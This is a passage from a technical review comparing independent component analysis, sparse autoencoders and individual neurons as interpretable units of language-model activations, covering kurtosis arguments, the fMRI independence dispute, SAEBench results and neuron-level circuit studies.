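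$$\beta \sum_i |w_i \cdot x| - \log|\det W|,$$

where $w_i$ is row $i$ of $W$. There is no reconstruction error, because a square dictionary can rebuild any activation exactly. The second term stops the scores from shrinking to zero. Olshausen and Field's loss has no such term, so they had to fix the lengths of the directions separately, as Cunningham and colleagues later did for SAEs.

In case A, the neuron axes and the feature axes are each orthonormal, so the determinant term is the same for both and only the sum of absolute scores matters. If each feature is active on 5% of tokens with strength $a$, that sum averages $0.100a$ along the features and $0.138a$ along the neurons, so the independent axes are also the sparser ones. FastICA's usual contrast, $\log\cosh y$, also favors the feature axes. It is close to $|y| - 0.69$ except when $y$ is small, so for heavy-tailed scores it works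 like a smoothed L1 penalty.

Rare activity also produces the heavy tails that ICA looks for. A feature that has a fixed strength on a share $p$ of tokens and is otherwise absent has an excess kurtosis of

$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 6,$$

which is 15 for a feature on 5% of tokens and 95 for one on 1%.

Optimizing for independence and optimizing for sparsity also give similar results on real data. In *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, Bell and Sejnowski (1997) ran Infomax on 17,595 patches of 12 × 12 pixels from four photographs of trees, leaves and similar scenes. Many of the 144 resulting filters responded to an edge at one place and one angle, much like the patterns Olshausen and Field had found by optimizing for sparsity. The principal components of the same patches were wave patterns covering the whole patch. The ICA filters also had more kurtotic outputs than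 the other uncorrelated filters Bell and Sejnowski tried.

### More features than dimensions

The equivalence requires a square dictionary, and case B does not have one. Its three features lie 120 degrees apart in a plane. For independent features with equal variance, the excess kurtosis of the scores along an axis at angle $t$ is the excess kurtosis of one feature multiplied by

$$\frac{\sum_i \cos^4(t-\theta_i)}{\left(\sum_i \cos^2(t-\theta_i)\right)^2} = \frac{9/8}{(3/2)^2} = \frac12,$$

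where $\theta_i$ is the angle of feature $i$. Both sums are the same for every $t$. If each feature alone has an excess kurtosis of 15, every axis in the plane has 7.5, so kurtosis gives no reason to choose one over another.

The log cosh contrast varies slightly with the choice of perpendicular axes and is best when one axis lies along a feature. There are three such pairs of axes, one for each feature, and they are equally good. The pair for feature 1 is (1, 0) and (0, 1), the two neurons that case B started with. ICA would return one of the three pairs, depending on where the search began, and the second axis would always mix two features.

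Overcomplete ICA keeps the assumption of independence but allows $A$ to have more columns than rows. It could in principle find all three directions, because each rare feature leaves a visible spike in the cloud of activations along its direction. But $A$ then has no inverse, so finding the scores requires a prior and usually a separate search for every token. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, point out that the scores are then no longer a linear function of the input, because the code uses only the directions it needs for that input. A researcher can therefore no longer read a component with one row of $W$.

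Standard ICA also lacks a separate model of noise, a limitation noted by Lewicki and Olshausen (1999). If we add one to overcomplete ICA and keep a sparse prior, we get the sparse coding model above, with the same impractical sum to approximate. Some overcomplete methods avoid this prior. Liu and Han's results all come from standard ICA, but they list overcomplete ICA among the next steps for language models.

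### Features that go together

Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009), in *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence*, give a simple test of independence for two features that are either on or off. The second must be on as often where the first is on as it is overall. Suppose each feature is on for 100 of 10,000 tokens. If they were independent, both would be on for one token on average. Rare features that are never on together are therefore almost independent, since their count of zero is only one token below that average.

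Nested features can be sparse without being independent. Suppose that "animal" is on for 500 of the 10,000 tokens and "lion" for 100 of those 500. If the two were independent, we would expect both to be on for five tokens, but both are on for 100. Both features are rare, so they suit a sparse method. FastICA cannot return both, because whitening and rotation always give uncorrelated scores, and the scores of these two features have a correlation of 0.44.

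| Pair of scores | Correlation | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| "animal" and "lion" | 0.44 | 15 and 95 |
| "animal other than a lion" and "lion" | −0.02 | 20 and 95 |

The second pair is nearly uncorrelated and has higher kurtosis, so FastICA will return something very close to it. The component a researcher would want to label "animals" then doesn't respond to lions. Absorption leaves the same gap in an SAE, but for a different reason. In FastICA, the gap follows from the whitening step, which makes the scores uncorrelated. The SAE loss doesn't require uncorrelated scores, so changing the loss can make the gap less likely.

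Features that merely tend to appear together, such as baseball and American place names, cause a milder form of the problem. FastICA has to shift at least one of the two components to remove the correlation, so that component's scores depend partly on the other feature. Bell and Sejnowski warn that a dataset may have no fully independent solution. For data such as natural images, where no linear code is fully independent, Olshausen suggested replacing the independent prior with one that includes dependence between pairs of sources.

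### Features that are usually on

Some properties hold for most tokens, such as being in English in a mainly English collection. The kurtosis formula gives the same value for $p$ and $1-p$, so a feature active on 95% of tokens is as non-Gaussian by this measure as one active on 5%. For the same activation strength, an L1 penalty is much larger for the 95% feature because it adds up activations over all tokens.

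| Share of tokens with the feature | Excess kurtosis | Average L1 cost per token, at strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 0.01α |
| 5% | 15 | 0.05α |
| 21% | 0 | 0.21α |
| 50% | −2 | 0.50α |
| 79% | 0 | 0.79α |
| 95% | 15 | 0.95α |

The symmetry arises because FastICA first subtracts the average activation. After that, only a token's distance from the usual value matters, whether the unusual tokens have the feature or lack it. The SAE's sparsity penalty applies to every token on which a unit is active. TopK has no such penalty, but a unit that is nearly always active takes up one of the $k$ places on nearly every token.

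An SAE with a decoder bias can avoid this problem. The bias can add the "English" direction to every reconstruction, and a unit pointing the opposite way can be active on the 5% of tokens that are not in English. This preserves the information, but the unit's label would be "not English". Sparsity also discourages dense units but does not rule them out. The GPT-2 unit that Ait Hou and Hwa found active on 47.5% of inputs came from an SAE.

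ICA has its own weak spots when a feature is active on around 21% or 79% of tokens, because its kurtosis then matches that of a Gaussian. Replacing kurtosis with log cosh barely helps, since the average log cosh at 21% is 0.367, against 0.375 for a Gaussian. These percentages assume that a feature has the same strength whenever it is active. Real features vary in strength, but a property that holds for about a fifth of all tokens could easily be hard for FastICA to isolate. At 50%, kurtosis is clearly negative, which FastICA can also use because it looks for departures from the Gaussian in either direction.

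### The brain-imaging dispute

Well before anyone applied ICA to language models, neuroscientists argued about whether it really selects for independence. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records activity in many small volumes of the brain, called voxels. ICA splits the recordings into maps, each showing how strongly one pattern of activity is present in each voxel. A voxel here corresponds to a token in a language model.

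Daubechies and colleagues argued that Infomax and FastICA succeed on such data because the maps are sparse. In their simulations, each of two maps was a 100 × 100 grid with random background values and a box of higher values. The algorithms received two mixtures of the maps and had to recover the original maps. When the boxes covered 15% and 20% of the grid and overlapped by exactly the amount that independence requires, both algorithms failed with one choice of distribution. When the researchers moved one box so that the two no longer overlapped, both algorithms succeeded, even though the maps were now dependent. When the boxes covered only 4% and 5% of the grid, the algorithms succeeded however much the boxes overlapped.

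They also scanned three people who were watching two flashing wedges. They varied the angle between the wedges to make the two regions of brain activity roughly independent or not, but this had little effect on accuracy. Accuracy mostly rose when they analysed a larger part of the brain, which made the active voxels a smaller share of the total.

Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013) replied in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence* that the failures came from the shape of the distributions. With medium and large boxes, the values in each map had two peaks and an excess kurtosis near zero. Infomax with its default setting is designed for heavy tails, and FastICA had been set to use kurtosis, so these distributions gave both algorithms little information for separating the maps. Calhoun and colleagues repeated the simulation with independent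 maps and added a very large box, which, judging from the distributions they used, covered about 95% of the grid.

| Box (share of grid, first map) | Excess kurtosis | FastICA error | Infomax error | Flexible ICA error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (4%) | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Medium (15%) | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Large (48%) | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Very large (about 95%) | 5.64 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

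An error below 0.1 counts as good separation. FastICA and Infomax did best on the very large box, which was the least sparse by the definition Daubechies and colleagues used. The algorithm in the last column can adapt to many shapes of distribution, and it did well on all four sizes.

Calhoun and colleagues also pointed out that two sources Daubechies and colleagues had built from Gaussian pieces were not themselves Gaussian. Each source switched between a narrow Gaussian and a wide one, and the two had excess kurtosis of 3.1 and 3.5. Daubechies and colleagues had taken ICA's success with them as a sign that it was using sparsity, since ICA can't separate Gaussians.

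The reply is convincing about what the algorithms respond to, and its point applies to activations too. FastICA searches for non-Gaussian scores in a language model as in a brain scan, and rarity is only one way to produce them. The very large box is the best evidence for the argument above about features that are usually on, although it comes from simulated maps rather than text. Calhoun and colleagues add that sparsity depends on which value we treat as zero. A box covering 95% of the grid is dense if we measure from the background, but sparse if we measure from the typical value, because the background is then a rare event.

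But the new simulations used only independent sources, so they could not show that independence is necessary. Calhoun and colleagues accept that ICA can separate some dependent sources and say that specialists already knew this. The scans are also inconclusive, because analysing more of the brain changes both the sparsity of the maps and their kurtosis. For language models, the safe conclusion from the other side of the dispute is that a meaningful ICA component need not be independent of the rest. Oyama and colleagues' results on word embeddings also suggest this.

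### Two sets of directions in the same layer

Liu and Han also compared their ICA directions with those of publicly released SAEs for the same three models. They first measured excess kurtosis on one million tokens per layer, after scaling every activation to length one. SAE decoder directions scored clearly higher than random ones, and ICA directions scored highest.

ICA's lead is unsurprising because FastICA searches for non-Gaussian scores. The result for the SAEs is more informative because they aren't trained on kurtosis, though a sparsity rule should tend to raise it. The comparison also puts SAEs at a disadvantage. Liu and Han scored ICA with the rows of $W$, which cancel out the other components, whereas they scored the SAEs with dot products with the decoder directions, which include interference from every overlapping feature. In case B, a feature present on 5% of tokens has an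 excess kurtosis of 15, but the dot product with its true direction has only 7.5. The SAE's own code sets small and negative scores to zero, so it could be much more kurtotic than these dot products.

For the second comparison, Liu and Han took each ICA component's column of $A$ and found the SAE decoder direction with the largest absolute cosine similarity to it. Most components had a moderate match, and the median similarity was moderate at every depth. They then examined the components with the lowest, median and highest similarity in a random sample of 50 per model. For each, they took the token with the component's strongest score and checked whether the matching SAE unit was active there.

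| Model | ICA component | Cosine with nearest SAE unit | SAE unit's rank among active units on that token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Water, removed | 0.10 | inactive |
| GPT-2 Small | The word "after" | 0.44 | 1 |
| GPT-2 Small | Conditional repetition | 0.75 | 14 |
| Gemma 2 2B | "71" in a contract number | 0.09 | inactive |
| Gemma 2 2B | Accusation of bad behaviour | 0.43 | 33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Female-centred narrative | 0.73 | 3 |
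| Qwen 3.5 2B | A certain name | 0.08 | inactive |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | Study protocol | 0.42 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | "Either/or" and "whether/or" | 0.68 | 3 |

The lowest values are no better than chance. The largest absolute cosine between one random direction in 768 dimensions and 30,000 others is typically about 0.15, which is more than the 0.10 for the "water" component. The medians of 0.42 to 0.44 are far above chance, but they still mean an angle of about 64 degrees. Even the best match in the table is 41 degrees away. In all six of the median and high cases, the SAE unit was active on the component's strongest token, so the two units at least overlap in what they respond to, but one token per component is too little evidence to say more.

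An ICA component can also be more closely related to the SAE's directions than a moderate cosine suggests. If the component is an equally weighted sum of five orthogonal SAE directions, its cosine with each is $1/\sqrt5$, or 0.45. A component that covers a broad topic, which the SAE has split into five narrower ones, would therefore look like a median case. Comparing each component only with its nearest SAE unit cannot distinguish such a component from one that really is different. Rebuilding each ICA direction from a handful of SAE directions and measuring what is left over could distinguish them.

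Liu and Han's plots of single sentences fit the idea that some ICA components are broader. In a GPT-2 sentence about a woman who stops at a bank, several ICA components stayed active across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash", while most SAE units peaked on one token or a short span. Some of this contrast comes from how each method computes its scores. An SAE sets weak scores to exactly zero, but an ICA score is a weighted sum that is almost never zero, so the ICA plot will look smoother even when both units respond to the same thing.

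## Direct tests of independent against sparse components

ICA and SAEs find different directions in the same layer, so researchers have tested which make better units. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues found that labels predicted the activity of SAE units clearly better than that of ICA units. In 2026, Liu and Han corrected the ICA fit and tested how well a few units capture a known topic. ICA did about as well as the SAEs, and better on one measure. The two results can both be right because the tests measure different things.

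### The 2023 comparison

Cunningham and colleagues compared five ways of choosing units in the residual stream of the six-layer model Pythia-70M: ICA, PCA, random directions, the stream's own 512 coordinates and an SAE with 1,024 units. For each method and layer, they labelled 150 units and calculated top-and-random scores with the procedure described earlier.

SAE units had the highest average scores, followed by ICA components. The SAE's lead was large in the early layers but shrank with depth. In layer 4 (the fifth of six, counting from 0), ICA did about as well as the SAE, and in the last layer the SAE was barely better than the alternatives.

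Either the SAEs or the scoring works less well in later layers. Later units may respond to more complex patterns, and their effect on the output is often the best description of them, but the explainer is given only the text that activates them. For example, one SAE unit in the last layer promotes various tokens for closing parentheses, so its function is obvious from the output. If most units in that layer are like this, the near-tie is mainly because the explainer isn't given their effects on the output.

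SAE units also did best on random text alone, especially in early layers. The researchers think this test understates the SAE units' lead. These units are active less often than the baseline directions, so a small random sample contains less of their activity.

The researchers also checked whether the SAE did better only because of its negative bias, which removes a lot of weak activity that can't be predicted from any label. To give PCA and ICA the same advantage, they kept only the strongest scores on each token, as many as the SAE keeps on average, and set the rest to zero. This closed only a small part of the gap.

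The result was less clear in the MLP layers, where the baseline was actual neurons. Many SAE units still scored higher than the neurons. But outside the early layers, fewer than half the units in a dictionary with twice as many units as neurons might be active enough to score. The rest get no score, so they don't lower the SAE's average.

### Sparsity or dictionary size

Even the smallest dictionaries that Cunningham and colleagues trained kept the SAE's lead, so the lead did not depend on having more units than dimensions. Larger dictionaries had about equally interpretable units but reconstructed the activations more accurately. ICA's limit of 512 components therefore can't explain why its labels scored lower, and the sparsity rule is a more likely explanation.

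However, a small SAE has another advantage, because it can learn the patterns that reduce its loss most and leave the rest of the activation in its reconstruction error, which nobody labels. ICA with 512 components accounts for everything in the layer, so its average includes any components that are mostly noise. Musil and Mareček found many such components in word embeddings.

The parts of the activations that an SAE leaves out can affect the model's predictions. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in layer 2 with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity on the Pile rose from 25 to 40. (A perplexity of 25 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens.) A full set of ICA components can rebuild the activations exactly, so using the ICA reconstruction instead would have left the perplexity at 25. The labelling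 scores don't reflect this difference.

In the 2023 results, SAE units with heavier-tailed activity also tended to have higher scores, though the correlation was weak (0.15 in the paper's table and 0.24 in its text). This hints that ICA selects for a useful property, which the paper suggests is why it beat the other baselines.

Liu and Han later found a possible reason for the link. ICA components with high kurtosis tend to respond to a single token or a short phrase, which is easy to recognise in a few examples. Those with lower kurtosis tend to depend on more of the preceding text. A high interpretability score may therefore partly reflect how little context a component depends on.

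### Was the comparison fair to ICA?

Cunningham and colleagues ran ICA on only about 4 million residual stream activations because it converged slowly, while the SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million. This difference probably mattered little, since Liu and Han later ran ICA on just 1 million activations per layer, in models with wider residual streams.

The quality of the fit is a bigger concern. The 2023 baseline used scikit-learn's standard FastICA, without the fixes that Liu and Han later needed for most layers of GPT-2 Small. The layers of Pythia-70M, the model used in the comparison, may have been easier to fit. If not, some of the "independent components" were directions on which FastICA had not converged.

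ICA's arbitrary signs could also have lowered its scores. The explainer receives only the fragments with the highest activity, so unless someone first corrects the signs, it would label the wrong end of about half the components that have a clear pattern at only one end.

The 2023 paper also included a causal test, but it compared SAEs with PCA and left out ICA. In the test, Pythia-410M completed sentences in which, for example, Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to someone. The correct completion is "Bob". The researchers also ran the model with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob" and recorded the units' activity at one layer. They then copied this activity into the run on the original sentence, adding one unit at a time, and measured how close the model's predictions came to those for the Vanessa version. If copying a few units is enough to bring the predictions close, those units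 must contain most of the information about whom to name.

Editing SAE units achieved the same change as editing principal components, but with fewer units and smaller edits to the activation. A dictionary trained without a sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, which again suggests that the advantage comes from sparsity. But the SAE edits never fully reproduced the target predictions, because the SAE does not capture the whole activation, and sparser dictionaries fell further short.

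PCA is a weak baseline in this test because it chooses directions by variance alone. ICA, which had been the strongest baseline for labels, might have come much closer to the SAE.

### Human ratings of neurons and SAE units

Bricken and colleagues trusted human judgement more than any automated score. One of them, Adam Jermyn, rated SAE units and neurons from their one-layer transformer without knowing which was which. The team divided each unit's range of activity into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them, to catch neurons that seem interpretable only at their highest activations. Jermyn rated 412 intervals from 162 units.

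The ratings had a maximum of 14 points, with up to 3 for Jermyn's confidence in his explanation, 5 for how well it fitted the active tokens, 3 for how well it fitted the tokens that the unit promotes in the output, and 3 for how specific it was. The team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The median SAE interval scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn could not suggest what it might respond to.

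SAE units also did better than neurons in automated tests. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote labels for the units and then used the labels to predict their activity. Its predictions were much better for SAE units than for neurons. Claude also used the labels to judge which tokens a unit promotes, and was right 74% of the time for SAE units and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. This last result is especially useful because SAE training does not use a unit's effect on the output, so a pattern in that effect is evidence that the model uses the unit.

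The difference in the human ratings is very large, but one member of the research team did the rating, and the model had 512 neurons. A judge may also recognise SAE units by how rarely they are active. Cammarata's audits suggest that neurons in a 32-billion-parameter model are much cleaner, though he used a different standard.

The ratings don't show that superposition made the neurons so hard to interpret. In other experiments, Bricken and colleagues trained models in which neurons typically activated one at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic.

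They explain this with a single neuron that is either on or off and four equally common features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron is on for only one feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron is on for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that mixes two features.

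### The 2026 retest

Liu and Han tested their repaired ICA components at two layers each of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. They did not repeat the automated scoring from 2023, and they labelled ICA components by hand without a matching sample of SAE units. We therefore still don't know how the repaired components would have done in the earlier comparison.

They compared independent and sparse components directly on two tests from *SAEBench*, a standard collection. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) assembled it because most earlier work had judged SAEs by measures of unclear practical relevance. The tests can also be run on other kinds of unit.

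Liu and Han compared independent components mainly with public SAEs. For sparse probing, the first of the two tests, they also included PCA and ITDA, a dictionary method that needs little training. On one Gemma layer, they added Matryoshka SAEs cut down to their first units to see whether a smaller dictionary would help.

Sparse probing measures how much a few units reveal about a known property. One of its datasets is AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic. For the topic "World", the test has four steps:

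1. Run the model on each article and average every unit's activity over the tokens. This gives one number per unit for each article.
2. On the training articles, find the $k$ units whose averages differ most between World articles and the others.
3. Train a linear classifier, called a probe, on those $k$ numbers alone.
4. Measure the probe's accuracy on new articles.

Either end of an ICA component can be meaningful, so Liu and Han split each component into two units, one for positive scores and one for negative scores. They did the same for PCA.

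Across eight datasets, ICA was competitive with the public SAEs and consistently more accurate than PCA and ITDA. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so ICA had at most 4,608 half-components to choose from, while one of the public SAEs had about 16,000 units. The cut-down Matryoshka SAEs did worse than ICA, so having fewer units does not by itself explain ICA's accuracy.

However, the test suits broad units, because it uses properties such as topic, language and profession and averages activity over a whole text. Averaging favors a component that stays active throughout a passage about finance, for example. A large dictionary should be most useful for rare features, and this kind of sparse probing provides little evidence about them.

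### Removing a topic

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether removing a few units removes one topic without affecting the others. It uses a separate probe for each topic. For the topic "World", the test sets the $N$ units most strongly associated with the topic to zero, rebuilds the activations and measures the drop in each probe's accuracy. The score is the drop for the World probe minus the average drop for the other probes. If removing ten units lowers the World probe's accuracy by 30 percentage points and the others' by 4 on average, the score is 0.26.

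In all three models, ICA scored higher than the public SAEs when $N$ was small or medium. Removing a few components had a large effect on the target topic and little effect on the others. As $N$ grew, the SAEs caught up with ICA and in some cases scored higher.

Liu and Han expected this reversal because the same number of units is a much larger share of a compact set. In GPT-2 Small, 500 half-components are about a third of a full ICA set, and it is hard to remove that many without damaging other topics. In a dictionary of 16,000 units, 500 is only about 3%.

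Splitting could explain ICA's lead at small budgets. If an SAE has divided world news into 40 narrow units of equal importance, removing ten of them leaves three quarters of the topic in place, while a single ICA component that covers the whole topic can be removed in one step. This advantage is useful to someone who wants to edit a topic with few changes, but it isn't evidence that ICA's components are closer to the features the model uses. TPP measures the effect on probes trained by researchers, not on the model's own predictions.

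### How reliable the benchmarks are

A lead on TPP is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found serious problems with the test. In one part of the audit, Chanin ran each benchmark five times on the same public SAE, changing only the random seed. The table shows how far apart two SAEs would have to score, with one run each, for us to be 95% confident that they really differ.

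| Test | Units used | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 1 | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing | 5 | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| TPP | 50 | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.345 | 0.039 |

For TPP with 50 units, the smallest reliable difference is nearly as large as the average score.

Chanin then trained 35 SAEs on synthetic activations with known features and checked whether the SAEs with better scores had learned better directions. For TPP with ten units, the ranking by score was unrelated to the ranking by direction quality (a correlation of −0.03). The correlation rose to 0.46 with 100 units and 0.60 with 500. But for all three numbers of units, SAEs with higher TPP scores tended to do worse on a second measure of quality, which was whether their units were active at the right times.

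On activations from a real model, TPP scores with 50 or more units fell as SAE training went on, as if training made the SAEs worse. On a related test, spurious correlation removal, a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests.

This weakens ICA's best result, because ICA led at the smaller budgets, where TPP is noisiest and least related to the quality of the directions. Noise alone probably doesn't explain the lead, since ICA led in all three models. It is harder to tell what a higher score means. The audit covered only SAEs, so TPP might be more or less informative when comparing SAEs with ICA. Liu and Han cite the audit and caution against relying on TPP alone.

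Sparse probing did much better in the audit. Its scores vary little between runs, and on single synthetic features they correlated with the quality of the directions at 0.49 to 0.76. Its main weakness is that it can be too easy. With 16 units, almost every synthetic SAE was over 99% accurate, although the average cosine similarity between an SAE's directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. ICA and SAEs could therefore get similar probing scores even if one had found considerably better directions.

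### Ordinary probes as a baseline

The most reliable test in the audit was a version of sparse probing that used 113 datasets. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) had collected these datasets for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which tested whether SAE units are better for probing than the activation itself.

Their main experiments used Gemma-2-9B. They trained some probes on 16 or 128 SAE units and others on the whole activation, using five standard methods such as logistic regression. For each dataset, they chose the probe that did best on validation data, then compared its test result with that of a probe chosen the same way from the five standard methods alone. With plenty of training data, an SAE probe did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, but including SAE probes among the choices made the average test result slightly worse.

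Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes with as few as two training examples, with very unequal classes, and with up to half of the labels randomly flipped. The probes gave no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions. They might be expected to help more when data is scarce or flawed, because a few meaningful units leave less room for overfitting.

SAE units often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. Given one English text with the phrase "living room" and one without, a unit labelled "mentions of living rooms" ranked the text with the phrase higher 99% of the time. For French texts, this fell to 64%. The unit was not active on the French phrase at all, so a more accurate label would have specified English.

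An earlier study found a small advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues show how a weak baseline can create such an advantage. When SAE probes could use every token but ordinary probes could use only the last, SAE probes won on 19.6% of the datasets. That share fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use every token.

Liu and Han's published comparison does not include an ordinary probe on the whole activation. Such a probe would be hard for a few ICA components to beat, because a full set of components is, apart from normalisation, the same activation in different coordinates. An ordinary probe can therefore use the same linear information in any combination. Sparse probing measures how well a method concentrates this information in a few units, which is useful for interpretation even if it does not produce a better classifier.

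An ordinary probe also needs labelled examples of a property that someone has already thought of. SAE and ICA units may reveal properties that nobody was looking for. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE unit that responded to ungrammatical sentences but often disagreed with the labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical judgements. A majority vote of three language models suggested that about 25% of the dataset's labels were wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the SAE unit was considerably more accurate than logistic regression.

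Even here the advantage was partly convenience, since the researchers later found that they could have discovered the labelling errors by examining the sentences where logistic regression disagreed with the dataset. They also note that probing is an imperfect test of SAEs, because even the model's true features might give only a slight advantage over an ordinary probe.

### Larger models and neurons

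The direct comparisons all use small models. Pythia-70M has 70 million parameters, and the largest models in the 2026 retest have about 2 billion. A larger model usually has a wider residual stream, so ICA can return more components, but the number of features may grow faster than the width. If it does, ICA would have to leave out or combine more features. An SAE dictionary can grow with the number of features, but a larger dictionary takes more compute to train.

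The retest also leaves out neurons, because Liu and Han fitted ICA to the residual stream, which has none. To compare all three kinds of unit fairly, researchers would have to fit ICA and an SAE to the hidden layer of an MLP block and run the same tests on the neurons there. The results from 2023 suggest that neurons would rank last, but those results are from Pythia-70M and a one-layer transformer.

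## Neurons tested again as units

In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested neurons again in models with up to 35 billion parameters, and neurons did much better than in 2023. Both the models and the way researchers measured neurons had changed.

### What earlier comparisons may have got wrong

Arora and colleagues pointed out that some comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP output instead of neurons. Those comparisons' poor results are therefore not evidence about neurons.

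Another problem is that neurons in recent models nearly always have some small nonzero value, whereas an SAE or transcoder sets most of its units to exactly zero on every token. A neuron's label therefore has to account for a lot of faint activity that the learned units don't have. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, recommend keeping only the 64 or so strongest neurons in a layer on each token and treating the rest as zero.

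They also recommend treating a neuron's positive and negative activity as two separate units. In a gated model, a neuron's activation is

$$a = \sigma(g)\,u,$$

where $g$ and $u$ are the dot products of the block's input with two different weight vectors. The function $\sigma$ is close to $g$ when $g$ is large and positive, and close to zero when $g$ is large and negative. If $g = 3$ and $u = 2$, the activation is about 6. If $g = 3$ and $u = -2$, it is about −6, and the neuron subtracts its output vector from the residual stream instead of adding it.

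For large $g$, the activation is roughly $gu$, which equals $\frac{(g+u)^2}{4} - \frac{(g-u)^2}{4}$. A strongly positive activation therefore needs a large $g+u$, and a strongly negative one needs a large $g-u$. Each corresponds to its own direction in the input, and Shabalin and Piotrowski report that the two directions are nearly at right angles. A neuron can be strongly positive for one thing and strongly negative for something unrelated, and a researcher who merges the two cases would call the neuron polysemantic.

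Shone and Dunlap found that the neuron that promotes "John" has an open gate only when its activation is negative, so it promotes "John" by subtracting its output vector. A labelling procedure that uses only the highest activations would miss this.

These corrections don't account for the poor scores of neurons in GPT-2, the Pythia models and the one-layer transformer of Bricken and colleagues. Those models have no gates, and Bricken and colleagues compared SAE units with actual neurons.

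### About 200 neurons for a choice of verb

Arora and colleagues looked for small sets of neurons that account for one behaviour. Researchers call such a set, together with the connections between its members, a circuit.

The behaviour was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". Harder sentences have a second noun between the subject and its verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb should be "does", not "do". For each of four sentence patterns, the researchers chose a circuit using 300 pairs of sentences that differed in grammatical number, then tested it on 40 new pairs.

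They measured the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one. Call this difference $m$. To test a circuit $C$, they set every unit outside it to its average activity, which gives $m(C)$. They also did the reverse, setting the units in the circuit to their averages and leaving the others alone, which gives $m(\bar C)$. With $m(M)$ for the intact model and $m(\varnothing)$ for the model with every unit at its average,

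$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where each $m$ is an average over the test sentences. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Suppose the intact model prefers the correct verb by 5 points and the fully averaged model by 1. If the circuit alone gives 4.8, its faithfulness is 3.8/4, or 0.95. If the rest of the model without the circuit gives 1.2, the completeness is 0.2/4, or 0.05. The second measure is necessary because a circuit can be enough for the task even though other neurons could do the same job without it.

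Testing every possible set of neurons would take far too long, so the researchers ranked neurons by their estimated effect. The estimate is the change in a neuron's activity between the two sentences of a pair, multiplied by the rate at which $m$ changes with that activity. This rate varies because the network is nonlinear. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages the rate over several intermediate values (ten here). A newer method, RelP, needs only one calculation. It treats the nonlinear factors, such as the attention weights, as constants for the given sentence. It also halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities. Without this halving, if the network multiplied 3 by 2, each factor would be credited with 6, for a total of 12, although the product is only 6.

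With integrated gradients, circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP output coordinates, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE units. RelP closed the remaining gap. About 200 neurons, counting the same neuron at two token positions as two, were then enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness in a model with 458,752 neurons. A poor method of ranking neurons had therefore caused part of their apparent disadvantage. The researchers also let the SAE's reconstruction error join a circuit as an extra unit, so the comparison was not unfair to SAEs.

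The 200 neurons had to preserve much less of a model's behavior than those counted by inneratom-ai, who found that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons per token. For that count, the model had to keep almost all of its accuracy on ordinary text, whereas Arora and colleagues required only that a model keep one preference between two forms of a verb. Setting the other neurons to their averages also preserves much of what similar sentences have in common, so the 200 neurons mainly have to supply the difference between singular and plural.

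In a second study, the researchers traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with a large estimated effect on the answer and picked out 23 whose automatic labels were especially meaningful. These fell into six groups: capitals, states, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Researchers at Anthropic had earlier used learned units to find the same six categories in a different model. Changing a group's activity changed the model's top answer in the expected way in five of the six cases. When the researchers suppressed the Texas group, for example, the model named the capital of another state. Across 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron could switch most answers from the capital to the state.

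The interventions are good evidence that these neurons do what their labels describe. But the researchers chose the 23 partly because they had clear labels, so the study doesn't show that the other 234 are equally readable. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Benchmark scores

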